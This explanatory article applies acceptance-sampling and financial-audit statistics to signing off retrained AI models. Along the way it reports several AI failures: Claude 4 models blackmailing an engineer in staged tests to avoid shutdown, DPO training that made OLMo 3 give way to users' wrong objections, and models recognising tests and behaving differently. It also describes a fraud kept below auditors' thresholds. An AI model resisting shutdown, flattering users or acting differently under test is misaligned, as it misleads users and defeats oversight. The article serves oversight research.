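# Approving AI behavior changes by sample: how many checks would rare, severe harms require?

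## What is being approved, and why look at only a sample?

Sampled approval means deciding whether to accept a large collection of things after examining only some of them. Factories do this with shipments of bolts, and auditors do it with a year of invoices. AI developers do it whenever they retrain a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the model produces far more text than anyone could read. The decision whether to put the new version into use is called the sign-off. The developer compares the new version, called the candidate model, with the reference model, an earlier version that has already been approved.

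A behavior change is any difference between what the two models do in the same situation. Most are harmless, and many are the reason for retraining. A value shift is a behavior change in what the model favors or is willing to do, and it may appear only in some situations. If those situations are rare and the harm in them is severe, a reviewer can read many answers, find nothing wrong, and approve a model that will hurt people. How much a reviewer must read to avoid that mistake depends on what they read, and therefore on how the change comes about.

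### How post-training changes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant.

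*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides post-training into two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate program, the reward model, on thousands of these rankings to predict what people prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Large Language Models* (2026), written for engineers, explains a common shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

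A developer retrains a model by supplying examples or scores rather than by editing a rule. The training algorithm then changes many weights at once, and the effects can reach situations that no example covered. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer who approves an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 lines that changed. A retrained model comes with no such list of changes. The tool described in the paper looks for differences inside two models, but a single comparison can find thousands, and only a small fraction may matter.

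### Models that take part in their own revision

A model can do much of its own post-training. It can criticize and rewrite its answers, write training examples, rank responses, or suggest changes to its developer's written principles for it. Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses Claude in all these ways. The company calls its written principles a constitution and treats them as the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 post introducing the current text, Claude uses the constitution to write documents about it, conversations in which it might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

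*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such dataset is made. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models, in fictional test scenarios, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The new dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The researchers split the constitution into sections and generate a scenario for each. Claude drafts the user's message, then reviews and improves it. A model drafts an answer with an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

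That last rewrite mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the test scenarios, and the researchers credit the rewrite with a nineteenfold reduction in misbehavior. As of May 2026, Anthropic had applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Models can also do the grading. In the research pipeline of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude models wrote the documents and questions, a smaller open model answered, and another Claude model checked each answer against a constitution. Training used this last model's verdicts as the reward.

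Even the principles were partly written by models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, names "several Claude models" among its authors. These models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. None of this implies that something has gone wrong, and most of what Kutasov and colleagues report is improvement. But a flaw in the reference model's judgment can now reach the candidate model by several routes, and a person might catch it at sign-off. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) that Anthropic does not state who must approve changes to the constitution. Each cycle of proposing a revision, checking it and accepting or rejecting it is a round, and errors missed in one round can lead to errors in the next.

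### Reading the edits or reading the outputs

An approver can sample before or after training. Before training, the sample comes from a finite batch of proposed edits to the principles or of training examples, and someone with enough patience could read the whole batch. After training, the sample comes from the candidate model's outputs, which are endless because every new user message produces a new answer. Nobody can list these outputs in advance, so the developer must choose which situations to sample them from.

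The advantage of reading the batch is that it can catch a plainly bad example before it does any damage. But a batch with no plainly bad examples can still change the model's behavior. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a small open model whose DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often the model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% of test conversations before the DPO stage to 32% after it.

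Yet the pairs looked harmless. Only 4% of them contained more than one exchange. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in on a point where it had been right in any of those. The cause was which model had written each answer. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, and the large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often. After training on that half with the labels swapped, the trained model's rate of giving way fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs made little difference. Even a reviewer who read all 260,000 pairs, rather than a sample, would probably have approved them. The finding concerns one behavior in small models, but it shows that inspecting the edits cannot replace inspecting the outputs. The change was easy to see in the outputs because it appeared in about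 one test conversation in three.

Edits to written principles are fewer and easier to read, but their consequences may be just as hard to foresee. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues believe that training Claude on even a narrow behavior often has broad effects. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. An approver who saw only the rule would find it sensible, but a model that learned to follow it even when it didn't serve the user might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

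### A shift that most outputs do not show

In an invented case, a developer notices that its model is too quick to tell people with relationship troubles to break up. It revises the training examples to encourage patience and open conversation, and the advice improves in nearly every case. But a few of the people who ask are planning to leave a violent partner. The reference model told them to keep the plan secret and contact a domestic violence service, whereas the candidate model tells them to talk the plan over with their partner first, which could get someone killed.

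Suppose one conversation in 40,000 comes from a person in this position, and the candidate model gives the dangerous advice in four out of five such conversations. Then one conversation in 50,000 is harmful. The other 49,999 are about recipes, computer code and ordinary quarrels, and the candidate model handles them as well as the reference model did, or better. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful one. A reviewer who reads the revised training examples finds good advice about ordinary quarrels. If the model has ten million conversations a week, 200 people a week receive advice that endangers them.

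The model fails 80% of the time in this situation, so a tester could expose the problem with a handful of prompts, but only after thinking of the situation. Anthropic notes that people write the standard tests for new models, so those tests cover only risks that people have already thought of.

### The statistical terms

The population is the full set of items that a decision concerns, such as all the training examples in a batch or all the conversations a model will have next month. A random sample is drawn from the population by chance, with every item equally likely to be picked. It supports conclusions only about the population it came from, so a sample of last month's conversations is a guide to next month's only if people keep asking similar things.

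The harm rate is the share of items in which the harmful behavior occurs, so interpreting it requires knowing what the items are. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both rates come from staged scenarios built to tempt the model, and they do not measure how often it would do anything similar in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on this kind of test, but the researchers say that the score reflects their current set of tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

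The tolerable rate is the highest harm rate that the approver will accept. A false acceptance is the approval of a change whose harm rate is at or above that rate. The confidence level is the probability that a check would catch a change that bad.

In a small example, a model proposes ten edits to its principles and one is harmful, so the harm rate is 10%. The approver has set the tolerable rate at 5%, so approving this batch would be a false acceptance. The approver reads three edits picked at random and will approve the batch if all three look fine. There is a 70% chance that the harmful edit is among the seven unread ones, so the chance of a false acceptance is 70% and the confidence level is 30%. Reading nine edits would raise the confidence level to 90%. To reach 95%, a common standard, the approver would have to read all ten. These figures assume that the approver always recognizes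 the harmful edit when reading it, but real reviewers miss some.

A clean result at 95% confidence means that if the harm rate had reached the tolerable rate, a check like this one would have exposed it at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of being safe. That probability also depends on how likely the harm was to begin with, which can't be determined from the sample.

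### Why reading time is scarce

Producing text now costs much less than having people judge it. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one human-labeled training example at about $1.30, compared with one to two cents for an example that models write and label. For data on helpfulness, the ratio is roughly 130 to 1. The human figure is an estimate from an earlier crowdwork project and covers only the labor for a crowdworker's quick judgment. A specialist who can tell good advice from dangerous advice in a crisis would presumably charge much more.

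Even a finite batch can take months to read. One of the first training sets that Kutasov and colleagues tried held about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it once would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. A larger version had 85 million tokens. Reading the 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, at one minute each, would take more than two working years. Each of these is a single dataset. The outputs have no fixed total, so no one can calculate what share of them a sample covers.

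Having another model do the reading seems to work tolerably well for routine judgments. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and a model judge compare the same 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks, and the model agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. Unusual ethical situations are harder for a model to judge. Kutasov and colleagues tried filtering transcripts with the model that scores Claude's answers in ordinary training, and it did worse than a judge with specific instructions. They suspect that the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good behavior in those scenarios. An automated reviewer may share the flaw it is meant to find, so people still need to do some of the reading, and how best to divide their time is a separate problem.

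### Rare harms and severe harms

The harm rate measures how often something goes wrong. Severity is how bad the harm is, and it doesn't affect the chance that a random sample will include that harm. If a spelling mistake and fatal advice each occur once in 50,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations is as likely to find one as the other. Severe harms that are also common are easy to find by sampling. If a model gave dangerous advice in a tenth of its conversations, a reviewer would find it in the first afternoon and reject the model.

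The approver accounts for severity when setting the tolerable rate. A developer might accept a clumsy answer in one conversation out of 100. For advice that could get someone killed, the tolerable rate would have to be far lower than one conversation in 50,000, because even at that rate the advice reached 200 people a week in the invented case. A check for a more severe harm must therefore be able to detect a lower rate, and a small sample with no harmful answers is weaker evidence that the harm is rare enough.

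## What does acceptance sampling in factories guarantee?

In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to check large shipments of telephone equipment without testing every part. In the method they published in 1929, the buyer decides in advance what failure rate would be unacceptable and how often a shipment that bad may be accepted by chance. Dodge and Romig then calculated which sampling rule would meet that limit with the least inspection.

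Military purchasing spread acceptance sampling. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-105D, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), came from a working group of the American, British and Canadian armed forces. The last edition was MIL-STD-105E, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled it in *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995) and referred buyers to civilian standards. The standard's international descendant is ISO 2859-1, whose current edition is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

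### How a sampling plan works

All these standards apply to lots, which are batches of items that a factory made under essentially the same conditions. The simplest sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The inspector draws n items at random from the lot, tests each one and counts the failures. The buyer accepts the whole lot if there are c failures or fewer, and otherwise rejects it.

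The probability of acceptance depends on the lot's true failure rate, p:

$$P_a = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability of finding exactly i failures in the sample. The factor $p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$ is the probability of one particular arrangement of i failures and n − i good items, and $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of such arrangements. The sum from i = 0 to c covers every result that leads to acceptance.

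Suppose a buyer tests 50 items from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than one fails. If 5% of the lot is defective, the chance of finding no failures is 7.7% and the chance of finding exactly one is 20.2%, so the buyer accepts the lot 27.9% of the time. If only 1% is defective, the buyer accepts it 91% of the time.

This binomial formula is right for an ongoing process with no fixed total, such as a language model producing outputs. It is nearly right for a lot much larger than the sample, because removing one item barely changes the odds for the next. A small lot, such as the batch of ten proposed edits in the earlier example, needs a different formula that accounts for the items already drawn.

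### The operating characteristic curve

The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of accepting a lot at each failure rate. It starts at 100% for a lot with no defects and falls as the failure rate rises. Ideally it would stay at 100% up to the highest failure rate the buyer permits and then drop straight to zero, but that would require inspecting every item without error. With a sample, the curve slopes, and whether a lot in the middle of the slope is accepted depends largely on chance.

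Buyers and sellers describe the curve by two of its points. The acceptable quality limit (AQL) is the highest failure rate that still counts as satisfactory, so the plan should nearly always accept a lot at that rate. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting such a lot. The rejectable quality level (RQL) is a failure rate at which the plan should nearly always reject a lot, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot that bad. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk.

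In an AI sign-off, the tolerable rate corresponds to the RQL. The consumer's risk is then the probability of a false acceptance when the harm rate equals the tolerable rate, so 95% confidence means a consumer's risk of 5%. The AQL can be mistaken for the tolerable rate, because the final draft of the current standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), defines it as the "worst tolerable quality level". According to a note to the definition, single lots as bad as the AQL have a fairly high probability of acceptance. In MIL-STD-105E, the smallest sample for an AQL of 1 in 1,000 is 125 items. An inspector who tests that many and allows no failures will still pass a lot ten times as bad as the AQL 28% of the time.

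ISO also notes that the producer and the consumer may be two departments of one company. This is usually the case when an AI developer approves its own model, but the consumer's risk then falls mostly on users who have no part in the decision.

Bringing the AQL and the RQL closer together takes a larger sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a lot of 500 items with an AQL of 5%, an RQL of 15% and a consumer's risk of 20%. Testing 51 items and accepting the lot if no more than five fail comes very close to these targets. Lowering the RQL to 8% raises the sample to 226 items, nearly half the lot. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, describes a different problem in military testing when buyers specify only one failure rate. The AQL and the RQL are then equal, and the producer's and consumer's risks must add up to 100%, so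 a buyer who wants a low risk of accepting a product at that rate will reject most products that just meet it.

### Five hundred items and no failures

When the plan allows no failures, only the first term of the formula remains:

$$P_a = (1-p)^n$$

For a sample of 500 items, the results are as follows.

| True failure rate | Chance that the buyer accepts | Defective items in a lot of one million |
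|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 10 |

The plan almost always stops lots in which 1 item in 100 fails. At 1 in 1,000 it is roughly as reliable as a coin toss, and at 1 in 10,000 it almost never stops a lot. With the usual 10% consumer's risk, its RQL is about 1 in 218. At 95% confidence, a clean sample rules out only failure rates of about 1 in 167 or higher.

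In the invented relationship-advice case, where one conversation in 50,000 was harmful, this plan would approve the candidate model 99% of the time. The reference model would pass only slightly more often, so the check barely distinguishes between them.

### Why "zero failures allowed" does not mean "zero defects"

The zero in a zero-failure plan refers to failures in the sample, but some people have taken it to describe the whole lot. Smith (1992), in *Zero Acceptance Number Plans and Zero Defects*, notes that some people consider such plans the only proper kind of sampling for a company that aims at zero defects. Yet a lot of one million items with 100 defective ones passes the plan more than 95% of the time. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Guidelines on Sampling*, which covers food inspection, states that no sampling plan can ensure that every item in a lot conforms.

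The strictness of a zero-failure plan depends almost entirely on the sample size. BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996), the British printing of ISO's guide to its own standard, mentions buyers who test a few routine items and accept the lot if all of them pass. If 10% of the items in a lot are defective, a buyer who tests eight will accept the lot 43% of the time.

Allowing no failures can also be a wasteful way to get a given level of protection. The plan with 500 items rejects a lot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about 39% of the time, which is wasteful if that rate is acceptable. An inspector who tests about 850 items and allows one failure has the same 90% chance of rejecting a lot with a failure rate of 1 in 218. But the highest failure rate at which a lot passes 95% of the time rises from about 1 in 9,700 to about 1 in 2,400, so fairly good lots are rejected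 less often. The Department of Defense offered a choice of this kind in MIL-STD-105E.

This argument is weaker for severe harms. A developer who finds one answer that could get someone killed will want to know why the model gave it, even if the plan allows a failure. A zero-failure plan is sensible here because every failure deserves an investigation.

### What protects the buyer over a long series

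Most of the protection in the factory standards comes from what happens after a rejection. ISO says its scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep average quality at least as good as the AQL. In MIL-STD-105E, two rejections within five consecutive lots trigger a switch to stricter sampling, and five rejections under the stricter plan suspend sampling until the producer has fixed the cause. The AQL is meant for a series of lots inspected under rules like these, and it provides little assurance about a single lot.

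Some factories can also limit the average share of defective items that leave inspection. When a lot fails, they inspect every item in it and replace the defective ones. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of lots of 2,000 items, which pass if a sample of 50 contains no more than two defective items. Good lots have few defects to begin with, and bad lots mostly fail and have their defective items replaced, so the average share of defective items leaving inspection never exceeds about 2.7%, however bad the incoming lots are. Individual lots can still exceed that figure.

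An AI developer can do the same with a batch of training examples, by reading the whole batch after a bad sample and removing the bad examples. But nobody can pick the bad answers out of a model's weights, so a developer who rejects a model has to retrain it, which produces a new model with its own faults. Approving a model therefore resembles buying an isolated lot. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense told users of MIL-STD-105E to consult the operating characteristic curve and choose a plan based on the worst lot they could tolerate, with a consumer's risk of 10% or 5%.

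### How the standards treat critical defects

MIL-STD-105E defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product hazardous to the people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to prevent a major system such as a ship or an aircraft from performing its function. A harmful shift in an AI's values would be a critical defect under this definition.

The older edition, MIL-STD-105D, had a special provision for such defects. The Department of Defense could require the supplier to inspect every unit for them, inspect every unit itself, and reject a lot as soon as anyone found one. It could also sample each lot and reject the lot if the sample contained a single such defect. The 1989 edition kept the definition but dropped the provision, leaving the terms of acceptance to the contract. Its tables stop at an AQL of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, and the department called them unsuitable where producers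 can achieve failure rates in the parts-per-million range. A rate of one dangerous conversation in 50,000, or 20 parts per million, is in that range.

The Department of Defense then set out to move suppliers from detecting defects by sampling to preventing them, in *DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), better known as *MIL-STD-1916*. Large private buyers had already begun to do so. In the early 1980s, for example, Ford required its suppliers to show that their production processes were under statistical control. *MIL-STD-1916* has the strictest rule for critical defects of any of these documents. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the contractor must either have a machine screen the product automatically for every critical characteristic or use a manufacturing step designed to be fail-safe. Sampling is then used to verify that the screening works. If a single critical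 defect turns up at any stage, the contractor must keep the faulty units from delivery, notify the government, find and correct the cause, and screen all available units.

ISO's approach is closer to the older one. ISO sets a very small AQL for the most serious class of defects, and the 2026 edition has a separate clause on critical classes. BSI is more explicit in the companion guide, which ISO recommends using with the standard. It explains that some defects are so important that every item needs to be examined, unless the test destroys the item. In that case, as with a fuse or a flare, the buyer has to accept some risk.

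AI developers could come fairly close to this after sign-off, but not before. Before sign-off, the future outputs do not exist, so no one can examine them all. ASTM, an American standards body, excludes cases like this, where no one can feasibly screen the product, from its own version of MIL-STD-1916. After sign-off, a second model can read every output before it reaches the user, which is fairly close to the automatic screening that the department requires. The developer could then use human readers to measure how much the second model misses. For critical defects, the military stopped using sampling as the main safeguard and now uses it to check the main safeguard. It looks like AI developers could do the same for any harm that a machine can recognize.

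### Do the factory's assumptions hold for AI outputs?

The arithmetic above works because the inspector knows what counts as a defect, the factory keeps making the product the same way, every item has the same chance of selection, and the test is accurate. AI outputs meet some of these conditions better than others.

Acceptance sampling assumes that an inspector can class each item as defective or not. A bolt either meets its written specification or fails it, and some AI harms, such as working instructions for a weapon, are almost as clear. A value shift is usually harder to classify. In the invented case, whether the relationship advice is good or dangerous may depend on a hint that the user drops in passing. MIL-STD-105E allows the unit of product to be a single article, a pair, a length or an operation, as long as someone has settled which, and an AI developer must likewise choose between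 counting answers, conversations and tasks. A reviewer who judges answers one at a time will miss a harm that builds up over twenty harmless-looking ones. The assumption can hold for a harm that the developer has already described precisely, but it fails for a change that nobody thought to define as a defect.

Stable production is in one respect easier for AI than for a factory. A model's weights do not wear out like a drill bit, so as long as the developer leaves the model and its instructions alone, the same situation will produce the same range of answers next month. The overall harm rate will still change as new users bring new requests. Retraining is a bigger change, like rebuilding the production line, so a clean record for the reference model provides little evidence about rare failures in the candidate. Truett stresses that the method applies only when all the samples come from the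 same population under the same conditions.

BSI also warns that poor goods from one source can escape notice when someone mixes them with excellent goods from another. A chatbot's traffic is a similar mixture on a huge scale. In the invented case, the good answers about recipes and computer code hid the dangerous ones.

Inspectors can easily draw a random sample from a lot in a warehouse, and developers can do the same with a finite batch of training examples or a log of past conversations. Developers can't randomly sample a candidate model's future outputs, so they use prompts from earlier users or prompts written by testers, neither of which fully covers future use. Inspecting a bolt also doesn't change its thread, whereas a language model can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it.

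The formula also assumes that defects occur randomly and independently of one another, as BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states. A random sample of conversations comes close enough to meeting this assumption, even if the harmful ones cluster in a few situations, but a set of 500 test prompts often falls short. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and rewords each ten times, the model will probably succeed or fail on all ten versions together, so the set provides little more information about rare failures than 50 prompts would.

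According to BSI, people and machines in factories also misjudge items close to the borderline, and inspection of every item can become superficial when money, time or staff run short. But a factory can check its gauges against a known standard, while reviewers of AI outputs judge text, often on questions where competent people disagree, and a harmful answer may be as fluent and considerate as a good one. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful answers, the plan performs as though the harm rate were half as high. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a plan that approves the model when the reviewer flags none of 500 answers would then approve it 78% of the time instead of 61%.

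## How do financial auditors sample for errors that are few but large?

A basic factory sampling plan counts each defective item as one failure, but financial auditors also have to consider the size of each error, because one false invoice for $1 million distorts a company's accounts more than a thousand false invoices for $100. Auditors judge whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. They usually examine only some of the transactions, so they sample in a way that makes the largest items the most likely to be selected.

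The international rules are in ISA 530, an auditing standard with several national editions. One is *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA. The American counterpart is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies publicly traded in the United States.

### How much error an auditor accepts

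Before choosing a sample, the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement. This is the largest error an account could contain, even when added to errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. It plays the same role as the tolerable rate in an AI sign-off, but is a sum of money rather than a share of items.

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor draws a different conclusion from a sample than a full examination would have supported. Auditors worry most about false acceptance, which means accepting an account that is materially wrong. Wrongly rejecting a sound account is less serious, because the extra work that follows will usually reveal the mistake.

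Non-sampling risk is the risk that auditors reach a wrong conclusion for reasons other than sampling, such as choosing a test that cannot reveal the error or failing to notice that a document is false. A larger sample does not reduce this risk. The PCAOB thinks good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That is hard to believe for AI outputs, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

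Auditors do count items equally when they test whether employees follow a procedure, such as getting a manager's approval before making a payment. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate of departures from the procedure is 5%, and the auditor finds none in 60 payments. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This is a zero-failure plan with about 95% confidence, since a true rate of 5% would produce a clean sample of 60 4.6% of the time.

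### Selecting dollars instead of invoices

To estimate how much money is misstated, auditors can start by separating out the largest items. The PCAOB tells them to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They can then divide the remaining items into groups and sample each group separately.

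Monetary unit sampling makes larger items more likely to be selected. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an older edition of a standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, describes the method as value-weighted selection. The auditor gives every dollar in the account the same chance of selection and examines whichever invoice contains a selected dollar. An invoice for $50,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for $5,000.

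Suppose an account has a book value of $10 million and the tolerable misstatement is $200,000, or 2% of the dollars. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if 2% of the dollars were false, it would miss all of them no more than 5% of the time. The number of selections is roughly

$$n = \frac{\text{book value} \times 3}{\text{tolerable misstatement}} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times 3}{200{,}000} = 150$$

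The factor of 3 comes from the 95% confidence level. The chance of missing all the false dollars is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. When $np = 3$, that chance is $e^{-3}$, or almost exactly 5%. With 150 selections and $p = 2\%$, the exact figure is $0.98^{150}$, or 4.8%.

The auditor lines up the invoices end to end, picks a random starting point within the first $66,667, and then takes every 66,667th dollar from there. An invoice for $100,000 is longer than the gap between selections, so the auditor always selects it. An invoice for $5,000 has a 5,000 in 66,667 chance of being selected, or 7.5%. The auditor cannot select a debt that the company never recorded, because its dollars are not in the line.

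The even spacing matters for large invoices because an auditor who instead drew 150 dollars independently at random would miss a $100,000 invoice 22% of the time.

The benefit over ordinary sampling depends on how the false amount is spread across the invoices. Suppose the $10 million consists of 20 invoices for $100,000 and 1,600 invoices for $5,000, in random order, and $200,000 of it is false.

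| False invoices | Chance of selecting none of them: 150 random invoices | Chance of selecting none of them: 150 evenly spaced dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Two for $100,000 | 82% | 0% |
| Forty for $5,000 | 2% | 4% |

An auditor who gives every invoice the same chance of selection will probably miss two large false ones. Selecting by the dollar removes that danger but slightly raises the chance of missing the forty small ones. It also finds partly false invoices more easily than wholly false ones with the same total error. If the same $200,000 of error came from invoices recorded at double their proper amount, their recorded value would be $400,000, and the auditor would be more likely to select one.

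### What a single error implies

IAASA requires auditors to project the errors they find onto the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample was a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

In the monetary unit example, each selected dollar stands for $66,667. If one selected $5,000 invoice is entirely false, the auditor projects an overstatement of $66,667. That is well below the tolerable $200,000, but at 95% confidence the true overstatement could now be as high as about $310,000, so the sample no longer supports acceptance.

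IAASA allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly, meaning one that does not represent the rest of the population, only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must first do further work and become highly certain that the error is unrepresentative. The auditor may then leave it out of the projection but must still count its own amount. If the errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. If the auditor cannot test an item because the paperwork is missing, and no other test is suitable, the item counts as an error.

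AI developers could adopt these rules almost unchanged. Suppose a developer finds one dangerous answer among 500 random conversations, fixes the model's response to that prompt and moves on. The developer has treated the answer as an anomaly without proving that it is one. If the service handles ten million conversations a week, the best estimate from that sample is 20,000 dangerous answers a week. The fix may have removed all of them or only one. The developer would have to test similar situations, and then draw a new sample, to find out. A reviewer who cannot tell whether an answer is harmful should count it as harmful instead of dropping it from the sample.

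### Why auditors get by with small samples

Samples of 60 or 150 would be far too small for the rare harms in an AI model. Auditors can use them partly because they tolerate fairly high error rates, and partly because the sample is only one of several checks. The PCAOB offers a simple model of how the checks combine:

$$\text{AR} = \text{IR} \times \text{CR} \times \text{AP} \times \text{TD}$$

AR is the risk the auditor will accept that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement gets past every check. IR is the risk that such an error arises. CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss it, AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as comparisons with expected figures, miss it, and TD is the risk that the sample misses it. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor accepts an AR of 5%, sets IR at 100%, and puts CR and AP at 50% and 30%. The sample may then miss the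 error 33% of the time, since 5% divided by 15% (50% × 30%) is a third. In the account described above, that would reduce the number of selections from 150 to 55.

Multiplying the risks is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose the company's controls also miss every error that the auditor's other tests miss. The chance that an error gets past both is then 30% rather than 15%, and the overall risk doubles to 10%. This is a particular concern for AI developers when models do much of the checking, because a reviewing model may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Kutasov and colleagues suspected this in Claude's case. Adding a third reviewer from the same family of models may reduce the risk much less than the formula suggests.

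### Errors hidden from the sample

Auditors cannot find an omitted debt by sampling recorded debts. The PCAOB therefore tells them to sample from a source that would include the missing items. They can check later payments for unrecorded purchases, or shipping documents for unrecorded sales. Monetary unit sampling is also poor at finding understated items, because an item's chance of selection is proportional to its recorded amount. A $105,000 debt recorded as $5,000 has the same 7.5% chance of selection as any other item recorded at $5,000.

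An auditor who looks only at large items also gives a fraudster a reason to keep each false item small. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described such a scheme in its 2003 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* against HealthSouth, a health care company with more than 1,800 facilities. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999, and that accounting staff had balanced the books by adding fictitious assets to the records of many facilities. According to the complaint, the staff knew that the outside auditors questioned additions at a facility only above a certain dollar amount, so they kept the false additions below it. They also varied the amounts, since equal increases everywhere would have looked suspicious. By the third quarter of 2002, the fictitious assets came to about $800 million, a tenth of the assets the company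 reported. HealthSouth agreed in 2005 to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's civil charges and admitted no wrongdoing, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives.

Monetary unit sampling has no size threshold that false entries could stay under. With a tenth of the reported assets false, an auditor who selected 30 dollars at random from all of them would have had a 96% chance of selecting at least one fictitious asset. But the auditor would also have had to recognize that the asset was fictitious. When the auditors questioned one addition, the SEC alleged, HealthSouth's staff altered an invoice from another facility to support it. When the auditors asked for lists of assets, the staff replaced the vague label on the false entries with the names of specific assets that did not exist. If the auditors had taken a larger sample, the staff might simply have forged more invoices.

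Diana Henze, a vice president of finance at HealthSouth, later told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that she had reported suspected fraud to the compliance department in late 1999. She said the compliance vice president who took her complaint did not have access to the information needed to investigate it.

### How frauds come to light

Tips like Henze's expose more known frauds than any kind of audit does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys fraud investigators every two years, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15% and managers reviewing accounts found 13%. External auditors found only 2%, even though 83% of the organizations had external auditors checking their financial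 statements.

These figures cover only detected frauds, so the 2% is not the share of all frauds that external auditors catch. Each investigator reported the largest case they had worked on during the period, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The median loss was $104,000, which in a large company would often be too small to count as a material misstatement. A register of AI incidents could likewise show how people discovered the known harms, but it would contain nothing about harms that users and developers never recognized.

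ACFE also found that organizations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those without, and discovered frauds in half the time. Organizations that carry out surprise audits probably differ in other ways, so the audits may not explain the whole difference. Still, the HealthSouth case suggests why they might help, since staff who don't know what the auditor will examine can't arrange the books around it.

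### Testing every transaction

Software can now compare every invoice in an account with every shipping record, which removes sampling risk from that comparison. The current American rules on such work are in the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), which apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Auditors may use software to test every item in an account, but the PCAOB does not require them to.

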